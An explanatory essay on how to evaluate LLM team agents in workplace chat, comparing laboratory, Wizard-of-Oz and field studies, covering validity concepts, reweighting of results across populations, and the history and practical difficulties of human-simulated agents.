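# Evaluating LLM Agents in Real Deployments Compared with Laboratory and Wizard-of-Oz Studies

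## Laboratory studies, Wizard-of-Oz studies and real deployments

Several software companies now sell AI agents that a whole team can use together in a workplace chat. Much of the research on how such agents should behave comes from short laboratory sessions with people who have just met, from video games, and from studies in which a hidden person played the agent. How much a designer can learn from those studies about an agent in daily use depends on who took part, what produced the agent's behaviour, how long the study ran and what the participants had to lose.

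*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's Team Agent offered to set up meetings for real teams to continue their chat discussions in person, one user appreciated the suggestion and another thought the discussion was going fine in the chat. Suppose that eight engineers share a group chat with an agent, and two of them have disagreed since the morning about whether to replace a database before the next release. After forty messages, the agent, unprompted, suggests that the two talk in person and offers to book half an hour that afternoon. They may be relieved, but if they were about to agree, one of them now has to turn down an unwanted meeting in front of six colleagues.

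An LLM agent is a system that uses a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to take actions over several steps, such as posting messages, editing files or filing bugs. The agent in the example has to read the thread, check two calendars and post a message to make its offer. If the engineers accept, it also has to create the calendar entry. A team agent is an LLM agent that several people use at once in a shared workspace.

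An agent is proactive when it acts without being asked and reactive when it waits for a request. If one of the engineers had typed "find us half an hour this afternoon", the same booking would have been reactive. A misfire is an unprompted action that the team did not want or had to repair. A persistent agent remains present from one session to the next, whether or not it remembers earlier ones. For example, it might be in the chat for six months and retain nothing about the meeting the team turned down last week.

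### Team agents on the market

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. One Claude serves everyone in a channel, so anyone can see what it is working on and take over the conversation from a colleague. It retains relevant information from the channel and can schedule work for itself over hours or days. Customers can also switch on what Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour, in which Claude posts unrequested updates and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet. Claude Tag is a proactive, persistent team agent with this setting on and largely reactive with it off, so two companies using it may have rather different agents.

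Slack (2026) launched its own agent, Slackbot, as a "personal AI agent" whose exchanges stay private to each employee, so it was not a team agent in the sense used here. Over the course of the year, Slack has shifted it towards team use and now sells it as an "AI teammate for the whole team". People tag it into a channel to work on a shared document or answer, and Slack promises human approval for every action it takes. Slackbot is therefore now shared and persistent, but mostly reactive.

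OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a third product, which lets a team build an agent once and use it together in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's product team has one that proactively answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new issue. Customers can require an agent to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as adding a calendar event. For the eight engineers, this would prevent an unwanted booking but not an unwanted offer, because the offer would already be in the thread when the agent asked for permission.

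Launch announcements are good evidence of what a company has built, but not of how well it works. For instance, Anthropic says that 65% of its product team's code comes from its internal version of Claude Tag. This figure measures output inside the company that makes the product, and does not show whether teams welcome the tool's unsolicited messages.

### Kinds of study

The table lists the main kinds of study a researcher could use to find out whether the meeting offer is a good idea, along with the usual conditions of each. A standing team is one that existed before the study and will keep working together after it ends.

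| Kind of study | What defines it | Usual users | What controls the agent | Usual length | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | The researcher sets the place and the task, and assigns participants to conditions at random | Recruits, often strangers to one another | Software, a fixed script or a hidden person | Minutes to a few hours | A fee or a score |
| Wizard-of-Oz study | A hidden person produces some or all of the behaviour that participants attribute to a machine | Usually recruits | The hidden person, known as the wizard | Usually one session | Usually little |
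| Field study | People do their own work | Standing teams, or individuals at their jobs | Usually the working system | Days to months | Deadlines, reputations, private information |
| Field experiment | A field study in which the researcher randomly assigns who or what gets the agent, or when | As in other field studies | Usually the working system | Weeks to months | As in other field studies |

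A laboratory experiment is one of the least expensive ways to isolate a cause. The researcher might recruit forty groups of eight, give each group the database dispute as an exercise, and have the agent make its offer in twenty groups chosen at random. If those groups settle the dispute sooner than the other twenty, by more than chance would explain, the offer is very probably the reason, because nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of groups.

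In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person plays the part of the agent, which lets researchers study an agent that nobody has built yet. For *Diplomat* (2021), a framework for agents in group discussions, five groups chatted about a matter of opinion and had to reach a conclusion. A researcher joined each discussion posing as an automated agent and followed rules written in advance. The researchers could see how an agent affected a group before they programmed one, and the results shaped the software that followed.

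The wizard's instructions can be much looser. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers spent 90 minutes on set tasks with an unfamiliar API, a library of ready-made functions that other programs can call. They sent questions over Slack to "Apiza", which they believed was an experimental virtual assistant. Apiza was actually a person with the library's documentation and a search tool, who was told never to reveal this but did not have to sound robotic. The programmers had to put every question about the library to Apiza. The researchers conceded that people would probably not use such an assistant this way, but said the rule was necessary to get programmers out of their habits. Because of this rule, the study can show what programmers ask an assistant when they have to use one, but not how often they would choose to.

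In a field study, people keep their usual work habits. Engineers use their own database and work toward their own release date, and they lose real working time if the agent wastes their afternoon. But a field study has no fair comparison unless the researcher adds one. If long arguments become rarer in the month after the agent arrives, the cause may be the agent or the end of the release. A field experiment addresses this problem by randomly choosing who gets the agent first. For example, twenty of a company's forty teams, chosen at random, receive the agent in March and the other twenty in May, and the researcher compares the two groups in April.

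### The features vary independently

The names of these studies refer to different features of their design. "Wizard-of-Oz" refers to who produces the agent's behaviour, "field" refers to whose work the participants are doing, and "experiment", strictly used, means that the researcher assigned the conditions. Most combinations are possible, so the studies do not fit on a single scale from artificial to real.

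Laboratory studies can use a live language model instead of a wizard. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people prepare food with an LLM-driven agent in the cooking game *Overcooked*, and Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) studied players of the word game *Codenames* who had an LLM assistant to suggest clues. Hughes and Habli (2026) include both experiments in their review, *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* Researchers can also use a wizard outside the laboratory. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) cites a 2021 paper by Mitchell and Mamykina on this practice, subtitled *Conducting Wizard-of-Oz Studies in the Wild*. "In the wild" is the field's usual phrase for people's ordinary surroundings.

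A study's length and stakes can also vary, whatever its setting. A laboratory study can bring the same group back every week for a term, or pay it well for a good result. A deployment can be brief. The people Qadri and colleagues interviewed about Team Agent had used it for between one week and five months. A study can also be realistic in one respect but not in others. The Apiza study used a chat program that many programmers use at work, but the researchers arranged everything else about the session.

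Groups of strangers might like the meeting offer when a wizard makes it, while a standing team dislikes it when an LLM agent makes it. Because the users, the controller, the length and the stakes have all changed together, researchers cannot tell which change caused the failure. A laboratory study that replaced only the wizard with the live agent would narrow down the cause considerably.

### What experiments on human-AI teams have covered

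Hughes and Habli, at the University of York, set out to discover what researchers have actually studied under the name "human-AI team". They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 and reduced 552 results to 53 papers, which report 54 experiments. They then borrowed a classification that psychologists had devised for teams of people, and sorted the experiments by four features:

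- interdependence: whether members work one after another, trade actions back and forth in a pair, or all work together at once;
- roles: whether members could swap jobs;
- leadership: whether one member leads throughout, the lead rotates, or several share it;
- communication: whether messages pass up and down a hierarchy, go through one central member, or flow freely.

Experiments that match on all four features form a cluster. Five clusters contain at least three experiments each and together account for 42 of the 54 experiments.

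| Cluster | Experiments | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person and one AI take turns, and the person is in charge | An AI suggests labels for photographs, some of them of dog breeds, and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs work together and share the lead | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator fly a reconnaissance mission |
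| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A pair with different jobs must cooperate to finish, and one leads | A person and an AI deliver orders in *Overcooked* |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | A pair does the same job and shares the lead | A person and an AI score goals in the game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

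The most common arrangement is one person in charge of one assistant, which makes up a third of the experiments. Qadri and colleagues cite the review for a higher share, "nearly half", but the count is 18 of 54. The review's only figure close to half measures something else. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition of a teammate would exclude 25 experiments, or 46%, because it requires the AI to have capabilities of its own and people to perceive it as a teammate. Pairs of one human and one AI, whatever their roles, are more common and appear in 34 of the 53 papers.

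These experiments are not very close to the example of eight engineers and an agent in a chat. Hughes and Habli class 29 of the settings as experiments or simulations, 17 as commercial games, six as games made for the study and two as educational, with no workplace category. In the experiment closest in size, six to eight students did management coursework with one AI, whose role was to answer their prompts. None of the 54 settings involved negotiation, in the sense of parties in conflict trying to settle their differences, although a disagreement triggers the agent in the example. The review also lists no setting that combines a single leader with free communication, as the engineers would if they had a team lead and a chat in which anyone can address anyone.

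Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and they acknowledge that their review may have missed work on "human-autonomy teaming", an older name for much the same subject. One author did the coding. When they label a team "long term", they are describing the job that the experiment imitates, not the length of the experiment. They count the dog-breed task as long term because classifying images could be somebody's regular work. A reader who took the label literally would greatly overestimate how many lasting teams the literature contains.

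Hughes and Habli conclude from these differences that findings from one cluster are unlikely to transfer to another. For instance, findings about sharing the lead from a study of *Rocket League* would be hard to apply where one person makes every decision. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how the teams are built. Hughes and Habli did not compare results across clusters to see whether they differ, and some findings may well transfer. For example, people might prefer short messages from an AI both in a game and in an office.

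A design that worked in one kind of study may not work in another. Methodologists treat this as a problem of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, tasks and times. For the meeting offer, the design includes the number of messages that triggers the agent, the wording, and whether the agent posts in the thread or writes to the two engineers privately. An hour in a laboratory may be enough to find out whether people understand the wording. It is a weaker guide to how the team will react to the fifteenth offer in a month, or to whether the agent can tell a quarrel from a friendly argument between old colleagues. The same problem arises when field results are applied elsewhere, since a trigger that suits one company's engineers may be wrong for its sales staff or for engineers at another company.

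## What it means for a result to transfer

Suppose a researcher runs the forty-group laboratory experiment on the meeting offer, and the groups that received the offer reach a decision 5.2 minutes sooner on average than the others. The engineers' employer wants to know whether to switch the feature on. To rely on this result, it has to assume that the offer caused the difference, that "minutes to a decision" measures something that matters, and that the offer would have the same effect on its own teams. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

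### Internal, construct, external and ecological validity

Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that what the researcher varied caused the difference in the outcome. The experiment has strong internal validity because chance alone decided which groups received the offer. If every group had settled one dispute without the offer and then a second with it, the groups might have been faster the second time simply because they had practised.

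Construct validity is the degree to which the things a study used and measured match the names the researcher gives them. The experiment recorded the minutes until a group announced its decision. Anyone who calls this "resolving the conflict" is assuming that the losing side agreed, when it may only have given up. The cause can be misnamed too. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in their textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, discuss a Montreal hospital where nurses gave surgical patients basic facts about surgery and a tour of the building. If only the facts helped the patients recover, "patient education" is too broad a name for the treatment. Similarly, "the meeting offer" would be misleading if the groups sped up only because a message interrupted them, since a reminder of the time might have worked as well.

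A reader can accept that the offer saved 5.2 minutes in the laboratory and still doubt the result's external validity. Such doubts are often about whether a result from one particular case applies to another, rather than to a broader category. In an example from Shadish and colleagues, someone knows how a preschool programme affected the reading scores of poor children in Memphis in the 1980s and wants to know whether it would improve mathematics scores in Dallas now. Similarly, the engineers' employer needs to know whether the result holds for its own teams this year, not for teams in general.

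These problems can all occur in one study. *More than a Judge* (2026) reports that feedback from an AI agent improved the reports of crowdsourced software testers. The testers may have improved through practice, and many used other AI tools during the tasks, which weakens internal validity. The same assessment scheme produced both the feedback and the final scores, so the scores may partly measure how well the testers learned to satisfy the scheme, which is a problem of construct validity. On external validity, the paper limits its claim to similar crowd-testing settings and does not extend it to in-house test teams.

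Ecological validity is the most confusing of the four terms. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) shows that psychologists have applied it to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods and data, often without defining it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and the fact about its surroundings that the cue indicates. If an agent treats forty messages in a morning as a sign of a quarrel, the cue's ecological validity in Brunswik's sense is how closely message counts correlate with quarrels in that team. Most researchers now use the term for how closely a study resembles everyday life.

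Holleman and colleagues object that "the real world" is too vague for a study to resemble, and advise researchers to name the particular context they care about. A study can match or fail to match a context such as an engineering chat in the week before a release, but even a perfect match does not guarantee that a result holds in other contexts. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a single-semester trial in which teaching assistants on a university course could use AI-drafted feedback after they had finished grading. The paper claims ecological validity because the trial was part of a real course, but warns that results may differ at other institutions or in other courses.

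### McGrath's trade-off

The psychologist Joseph McGrath argued that researchers want results that are general across people, precise in measurement and realistic in situation, but no single study can maximize all three because steps that increase one tend to reduce another. Mutlu presents this argument in *Methodological Choices*, university lecture slides on human-computer interaction, and advises students to try for all three anyway.

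To measure the effect of the meeting offer precisely, a researcher can give every group the same dispute and prevent interruptions, but then the groups are no longer doing their own work. Observing working teams keeps the situation real, but one team may be arguing about a database and another about holiday cover, so it is hard to tell what made one argument shorter. A survey of two thousand employees at a hundred companies would cover far more kinds of people, but it would record only how they imagine they would respond to a meeting offer, with no actual dispute or agent involved.

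A field experiment combines random assignment with real work, but Grant and Wall (2009) point out in *The Neglected Science and Art of Quasi Experimentation* that random assignment can disturb what the researcher wants to study. For instance, randomly allocating people to teams may create an artificial social situation in which members lack complementary skills. Randomly assigning the agent to existing teams avoids this particular problem.

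McGrath's argument is an observation about research practice, not a theorem, and chat software has weakened it a little. The software timestamps every message, so a researcher can measure the length of a real dispute to the second without interrupting anyone. This improves precision and realism at the same time, but it doesn't improve generality if all the timestamps come from one company.

### The argument against relying on the laboratory

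The case against switching the feature on because of the 5.2 minutes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The effect of the offer depends on certain conditions, such as whether the people in the group already know one another.
2. The workplace differs from the laboratory in those conditions.
3. Therefore the laboratory estimate alone does not license a claim about the workplace.

The first premise is hard to dispute in its general form. Shadish and colleagues compare a cause to a match, which starts a forest fire only if there are dry leaves and no rain. Researchers often do not know which conditions their own results depend on. In the 1990s a Boston laboratory reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the result, even with supplies from the same laboratory, until they travelled to Boston to learn how to store, handle and inject the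 drug.

But if every effect depends on some conditions, the premise counts equally against every study, and people still rely on many findings. Shadish and colleagues note that few education researchers object to the claim that assigning and grading homework raises achievement, although the size of the gain surely varies from school to school. They consider a condition most important when it changes the direction of an effect, because the treatment then helps some people and harms others. The first premise counts against the meeting offer only if someone can name such a condition. Familiarity is a plausible one, since colleagues of five years may already know how to end an argument, and studies comparing strangers with established teams can test it.

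For the argument to work, the second premise must identify a difference in the conditions that the effect depends on. Finding some difference is easy. Human-AI experiments use games more often than offices, and many do not use a working AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI advice, counts about seven studies, a third of its sample, in which researchers simulated the AI. But *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (Berkowitz and Donnerstein, 1982) argued that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, not on how the setting looks. A plain room where participants care a great deal about which database wins may therefore be a better copy of work than a rented office with whiteboards where nobody cares.

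The conclusion, which people sometimes overstate, is only that the employer needs some further assumption or evidence before relying on the 5.2 minutes. The offer may or may not work in the workplace. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature is full of "threats", explanations of how a result might fail elsewhere, but has very little on "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a researcher may carry it over. They suspect that researchers prefer threats because listing them looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

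### Reweighting a laboratory result

One licensing assumption leads to a simple formula. Suppose that the effect differs between kinds of group, but that within each kind it is the same in the laboratory as in the target, the place where someone wants to use the result. Then:

effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

Pearl and Bareinboim write the probability of outcome y in the target population under treatment x as P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all values of z. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y among people of kind z when an experimenter imposes treatment x, and P\*(z) is the share of people of kind z in the target. The effect is the difference between the total probability with the treatment and without it. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New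 York, where people are older on average. The researchers take the effect at each age from the trial and the share of people at each age from New York's population data.

For the meeting offer, let z indicate whether a group's members are strangers or a standing team. The figures below are invented. They are positive when the offer speeds up a decision and negative when it delays one.

| Kind of group | Effect of the offer | Share in the laboratory | Share in the workplace |
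|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | +6 minutes | 90% | 10% |
| Standing teams | −2 minutes | 10% | 90% |

In the laboratory the average effect is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = +5.2 minutes. In the workplace it is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2 minutes. The offer affects strangers the same way in both places, and the same is true of standing teams. The change in the mix of the two groups is enough to turn a useful feature into a nuisance. An employer that looked only at the +5.2 would not expect this, although the laboratory had collected the data needed to predict it.

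Those data may be very sparse. Ten percent of forty groups is four standing teams, perhaps two that received the offer and two that did not. If the time to a decision varies between similar groups with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the laboratory's +5.2 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about three minutes. The standard error of the reweighted −1.2 is about nine minutes, because four teams now carry nine-tenths of the weight. The employer would have learned that it should not trust the +5.2, but would have learned very little about what to expect instead.

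If the laboratory recruited no standing teams, the researcher cannot use the formula because one of its terms is missing. Let e be the unknown effect on standing teams, in minutes saved. The effect in the workplace is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × e, or 0.6 + 0.9e. If e is +6, the offer saves six minutes at work, and if e is −2, it adds 1.2 minutes. The offer breaks even if it delays standing teams by about forty seconds, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether the actual effect is better or worse than that. Testing another four thousand groups of strangers would make the +6 very precise but leave e just as uncertain. The researcher has to study some standing teams or defend an assumption about how they would react.

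The same gap can arise for any condition that the laboratory held constant. If every session has low stakes, researchers have no group from which to estimate the effect under high stakes. They also cannot estimate the effect of a fifteenth offer if every group receives only one.

Reweighting can also fail when every group is present, if the researcher has grouped people by the wrong feature. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill in the Los Angeles trial. They suppose that skill does not influence the treatment's effect and is only correlated with age, which nobody recorded. If New Yorkers differ in skill because they are older, the effect may differ too. If they are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learned the language earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment. The data on skill look the same either way, so the researcher has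 to know something about why skill differs to choose the right formula.

A team's age in months could mislead an employer in this way. If what matters is how well people know one another, a year-old team that talks every day is very different from one that meets once a quarter. A researcher also cannot use the simple formula with a feature that the offer itself changes, such as how heated the thread becomes afterwards.

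In practice, people and places differ in many ways at once. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, point out that reweighting can balance only the characteristics that researchers have measured. They doubt, for example, that anyone could convincingly reweight the university students in a Canadian bribery experiment to resemble the temporary workers in its counterpart in Burkina Faso.

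### Experiments that are not meant to transfer

In a well-known 1983 defence of artificial experiments, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault a laboratory study for failing to generalise when the researchers never meant to generalise from it. An experiment may test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Artificial conditions can also strengthen a finding, for example when an effect appears in circumstances that should have prevented it.

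In 1968, Dallett and Wilcox had people study lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. They recalled the words best when their heads were in the box again. The experiment tested the idea that people remember better in the surroundings where they learned, so it did not need to show how the box affects memory in everyday life. In 1975, Godden and Baddeley found the same pattern in scuba divers, who recalled words learned underwater better when they were underwater.

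A laboratory study of the meeting offer could be of this kind. Suppose a researcher believes people resent the offer because it reveals to their colleagues that they are quarrelling. If that is right, a private offer should annoy people less than a public one, even among strangers. If strangers dislike both equally, that is evidence against the theory. The researcher can learn this without claiming anything about how many minutes the offer would save a team of engineers.

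Mook's defence does not refute either premise. It shows that the conclusion does not count against an experiment whose author makes no claim about the workplace. An employer that switches the feature on because groups in a laboratory saved 5.2 minutes is making such a claim, and so is a designer who copies a forty-message trigger from an experiment into a product. A theory that has survived laboratory tests can still help them decide which conditions to check. For example, if public embarrassment is the problem, the designer should find out who can see the offer before working on its wording.

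### How often laboratory and field results agree

Laboratory studies can also be defended by their record of agreement with field studies. If differences between laboratory and workplace usually mattered, field studies would often contradict laboratory studies of the same question. In 1999 Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman tested this using 21 meta-analyses, papers that statistically combine many studies of one topic. From these they took 38 pairs of average effects, each pairing a laboratory effect with a field effect on the same topic. The laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. The researchers concluded that the psychological laboratory had been finding truths rather than trivialities.

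Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. He found almost the same correlation, 0.71, when he left out one extreme pair, and 0.64 when he included it. He then divided the comparisons by field and by the size of the laboratory effect.

| Comparisons | Correlation | Effects that changed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|
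| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large laboratory effects | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small laboratory effects | 0.47 | 23% |

Much of the strong overall correlation comes from industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.55. Mitchell suggests that researchers in this field may have taken more care over external validity because their colleagues distrust laboratory studies.

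This is evidence in favour of the laboratory. Someone who knows only that an effect appeared in a psychological experiment can reasonably expect the same direction in the field, and can be fairly confident of it if the effect is large. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, sensibly concluded that testing ideas first in the laboratory and then in real settings has worked well for workplace research, but that average agreement between the two does not guarantee the strength or even the direction of any one effect.

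The correlation also doesn't measure whether effects are the same size in both settings. If every effect were half as large in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1. In the 1999 comparison, social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, had an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. Flattery improved people's evaluations of the flatterer by 0.38 standard deviations in the laboratory and slightly worsened them in the field. Across Mitchell's topics, the gap between the two settings averaged almost zero, but its standard deviation was 0.18, slightly larger than the average effect of 0.17. These results are therefore of little help to a designer who needs to know whether the offer saves six minutes or one.

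It is also unclear which row of the table applies to a team agent. The agent's meeting offer could equally count as behaviour in organisations, where Mitchell found a correlation of 0.97 across 18 comparisons, or as group and interpersonal processes, where he found 0.58 across 33. None of his comparisons involved an LLM agent. They also covered only topics with enough research for a meta-analysis, and this selection probably favours robust effects over the average new finding.

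Coppock and Green reviewed experiments on political and economic behaviour that had both laboratory and field versions, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. They urge caution about this figure because researchers choose which pairs to compare and which results to publish. These reviews make it reasonable to treat a laboratory result as a first guess about the result in a workplace, and a better guess when the effect is large, but they do not provide the missing estimate of the effect on standing teams.

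### Field results have to transfer too

A field study is closer to the employer's question, but its result also comes from particular people in a particular place. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes two field studies with opposite results about who gains from AI. In a telemarketing firm, a field experiment assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without help from an AI chatbot. The AI helped skilled staff most. It filtered out uninterested customers, so less skilled staff spent more of their time on difficult cases and became slower. In customer support, where a chatbot advised staff during their conversations, less skilled staff gained most.

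AI widened the gap between strong and weak staff in the telemarketing study but narrowed it in the customer-support study, so a manager who had read only one of them could be misled about what to expect. The review attributes the difference to the division of work, because the AI took over part of the job at the telemarketing firm and assisted with the whole job at the customer-support firm. This is plausible, but the companies, customers and tasks also differed, so two studies cannot establish it.

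*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial state the population, task, organisation and AI version to which its findings should apply. It advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general. This applies to office trials as well as laboratory ones. An agent becomes a different configuration when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

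Suppose the engineers' employer runs a field experiment and correctly finds that the meeting offer slows its teams by 1.2 minutes. A consultancy reads the result and leaves the feature off. But the consultancy assembles new groups for each client, and 80% of them are strangers. If the offer still saves strangers 6 minutes and slows standing teams by 2, it would save the consultancy an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4 minutes. The laboratory estimate of 5.2 minutes saved would have been a much better guide than the field result. If the employer had published separate effects for strangers and standing teams, the consultancy could have calculated its own average.

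## What a human operator reveals and hides about an agent

The reweighting calculation assumed that the same agent makes the meeting offer in the laboratory and at work. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person makes the offer in the laboratory, while software makes it at work. The result may not transfer even if the participants, the task and the stakes match, because the person may be better or worse than the software at choosing when to speak.

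### From the ticket machine to the Linköping guide

Researchers used people to simulate computers before the method had a name. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes a 1971 test of an airline ticket machine in which a human operator secretly handled the machine's communication with the booking system. In 1975, Malhotra asked people to solve a management problem by typing questions in ordinary English to a "perfect" computer system. The experimenter wrote the answers, and few participants realised this before being told afterwards.

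Two projects in the early 1980s gave the Wizard-of-Oz method its usual form. In one, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz studied how well people would tolerate an imperfect "listening typewriter", a machine that takes dictation. The participant spoke into a microphone, and a typist in the next room typed the words. Software replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of Xs before the text appeared on the participant's screen. This setup simulated speech recognition that computers could not yet do, with the limited vocabulary a real machine would have had.

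J. F. Kelley used a similar arrangement to develop a calendar program that understood English. The first run used no language software, and the experimenter simulated the whole system. In the second run, fifteen people used a working program, and the experimenter intervened only to keep the dialogue going. The program's vocabulary grew after each session, so new participants used fewer and fewer words that were missing from it, and the experimenter gradually stopped intervening. Six more people then tried the finished program. Kelley called the method the "OZ paradigm", after the fraud behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Kelley (2018) recalled that the letters had also stood for "Offline Zero", because the aim was to improve the software until it worked without human help.

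*Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993), the most practical early guide, starts from the fact that people adapt their language to whoever they are addressing. Conversations between people are therefore a poor model of how people will write to a computer. Conversations with an existing computer are not much better, because users have already adapted to its limits. A wizard lets participants write freely to something they believe is a machine.

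The Linköping group told participants that they were using a computer system and gave them a task with many acceptable solutions, such as arranging a holiday in the Greek islands. If the instructions were too detailed, participants would repeat the researchers' wording. Because people type slowly and make spelling mistakes, the wizard picked replies from menus that held about forty pages of ready-made text, and could edit a reply before sending it. One menu item immediately sent "Wait ..." while the wizard looked for an answer. In a simulated wine adviser, a wizard who did not know what to do could fake a system crash.

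Some of these simulations needed 20 to 40 pilot sessions before the researchers were satisfied. After each real session, they explained the deception and offered to destroy the data. None of the participants in the first series had suspected a simulation, but two in a later series had.

The group had less success with systems that give advice. Wizards found it hard to give the same answer to similar questions from different users, or even from the same user. Anyone simulating a team agent may face the same problem, because an offer to book a meeting is advice about how to settle an argument. Speed also remained a problem. In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, first published in 2014, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024) report interviews with 20 researchers and designers who had run wizard studies. Nine named the wizard's delays as a problem, and seven named the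 difficulty of hiding the wizard.

### Conditions for a usable simulation

*Simulating speech systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reviewed the Wizard-of-Oz method and suggested general rules for it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) credits Fraser and Gilbert with three requirements: the simulation must be possible, it must be possible to specify the future system, and the simulation must convince participants that no person is operating it. *Design by simulation*, a section of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, explains these requirements in more detail.

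A person can simulate an agent only if they can do its job in the time available. A wizard can follow one chat thread and offer a meeting, but can't search two years of a company's messages between one remark and the next. A study of an agent that does this needs to give the wizard real search software.

The researcher has to describe the future system's behaviour before the study begins, often more precisely than a programmer would need to build it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the wizard is simulating it correctly. According to the handbook, this is circular, because researchers often run a wizard study to find out what the system should do. The handbook's solution is to work in phases, in which the wizard acts almost freely at first and the researchers use the results to write tighter rules for the next phase. Specifying behaviour in advance is particularly hard for an LLM agent,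 because its developers can write down what they want it to do but learn what it actually does by testing it.

Researchers can more easily convince participants that they are talking to a machine in a text chat than in speech, where the wizard's voice also has to be disguised. The handbook suggests sending text a line at a time so that participants cannot watch the wizard typing. The wizard should also use only knowledge that the machine would have.

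That last rule concerns recognition, the handbook's term for what the wizard may notice and understand. Production is what the wizard may say or do. A researcher can restrict production with a list of twenty permitted messages, but restricting recognition is much harder because a person cannot choose to miss the sarcasm in a remark.

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011 and found that researchers dealt with production far more often than with recognition.

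| What the experiment did or reported | Share of the 54 experiments |
|---|---|
| Constrained what the wizard could produce | 90.7% |
| Constrained what the wizard could recognise | 11% |
| Reported measuring the wizard's errors | 3.7% |
| Reported training the wizard beforehand | 5.4% |
| Reported using the method in repeated rounds of design | 24.1% |

About 49 of the experiments Riek looked at limited the wizard's output, about six limited the wizard's understanding, and two reported how often the wizard got something wrong. Some researchers may have trained their wizards or counted errors without saying so. Riek also looked only at robots, and the newest of these experiments is now fifteen years old. But later tools also make it easy to limit the wizard's output more than the wizard's understanding. *WoZ4U* (Rietz, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) describes a control panel for a popular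 robot, with buttons for prepared phrases and gestures and a live feed from the robot's camera and microphone. The buttons limit what the wizard can do, but the wizard can still use everything a person would see and hear in the feed.

The low figure for repeated rounds matters because Kelley's original plan ended with people using the real program. A researcher who stops after the first round never finds out how much the success depended on the wizard.

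### The work that wizards do unnoticed

Porcheron and colleagues filmed themselves running a Wizard-of-Oz study to see what the work involves. They asked 21 people to give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher explained the tasks. Another, who appeared to be observing, sat in the same room and controlled the robot's movements from a tablet and its voice from a laptop. The two had a written protocol and an outline of which requests should work.

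The robot's app could take about 30 seconds to register which area to clean. Pilot sessions had shown that people usually chose the nearest area first, so the wizard selected it before the participants spoke, while the other researcher was still explaining the task. When one participant told the robot to "move forward and clean", the robot answered and set off within seconds.

The outline did not cover everything people said. For example, the researchers had not planned to accept the word "move". When an early participant used it, the wizard decided on the spot to allow it, and then had to allow it for everyone else. The researchers recorded such decisions on sticky notes to keep later sessions consistent.

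When a participant told the robot to stop, the wizard had the right reply ready before the participant finished speaking. The wizard then pressed the button that sends the robot home instead of the one that stops it, because a robot stopped in the middle of the floor could lose track of its location. The robot paused for about half a minute before heading home, so it appeared to obey. Later the robot did get lost. The other researcher said aloud that it seemed to have a problem, and the wizard typed "I have a problem" for it to say. This unscripted reply told the participant what was happening without revealing that a person was controlling the robot.

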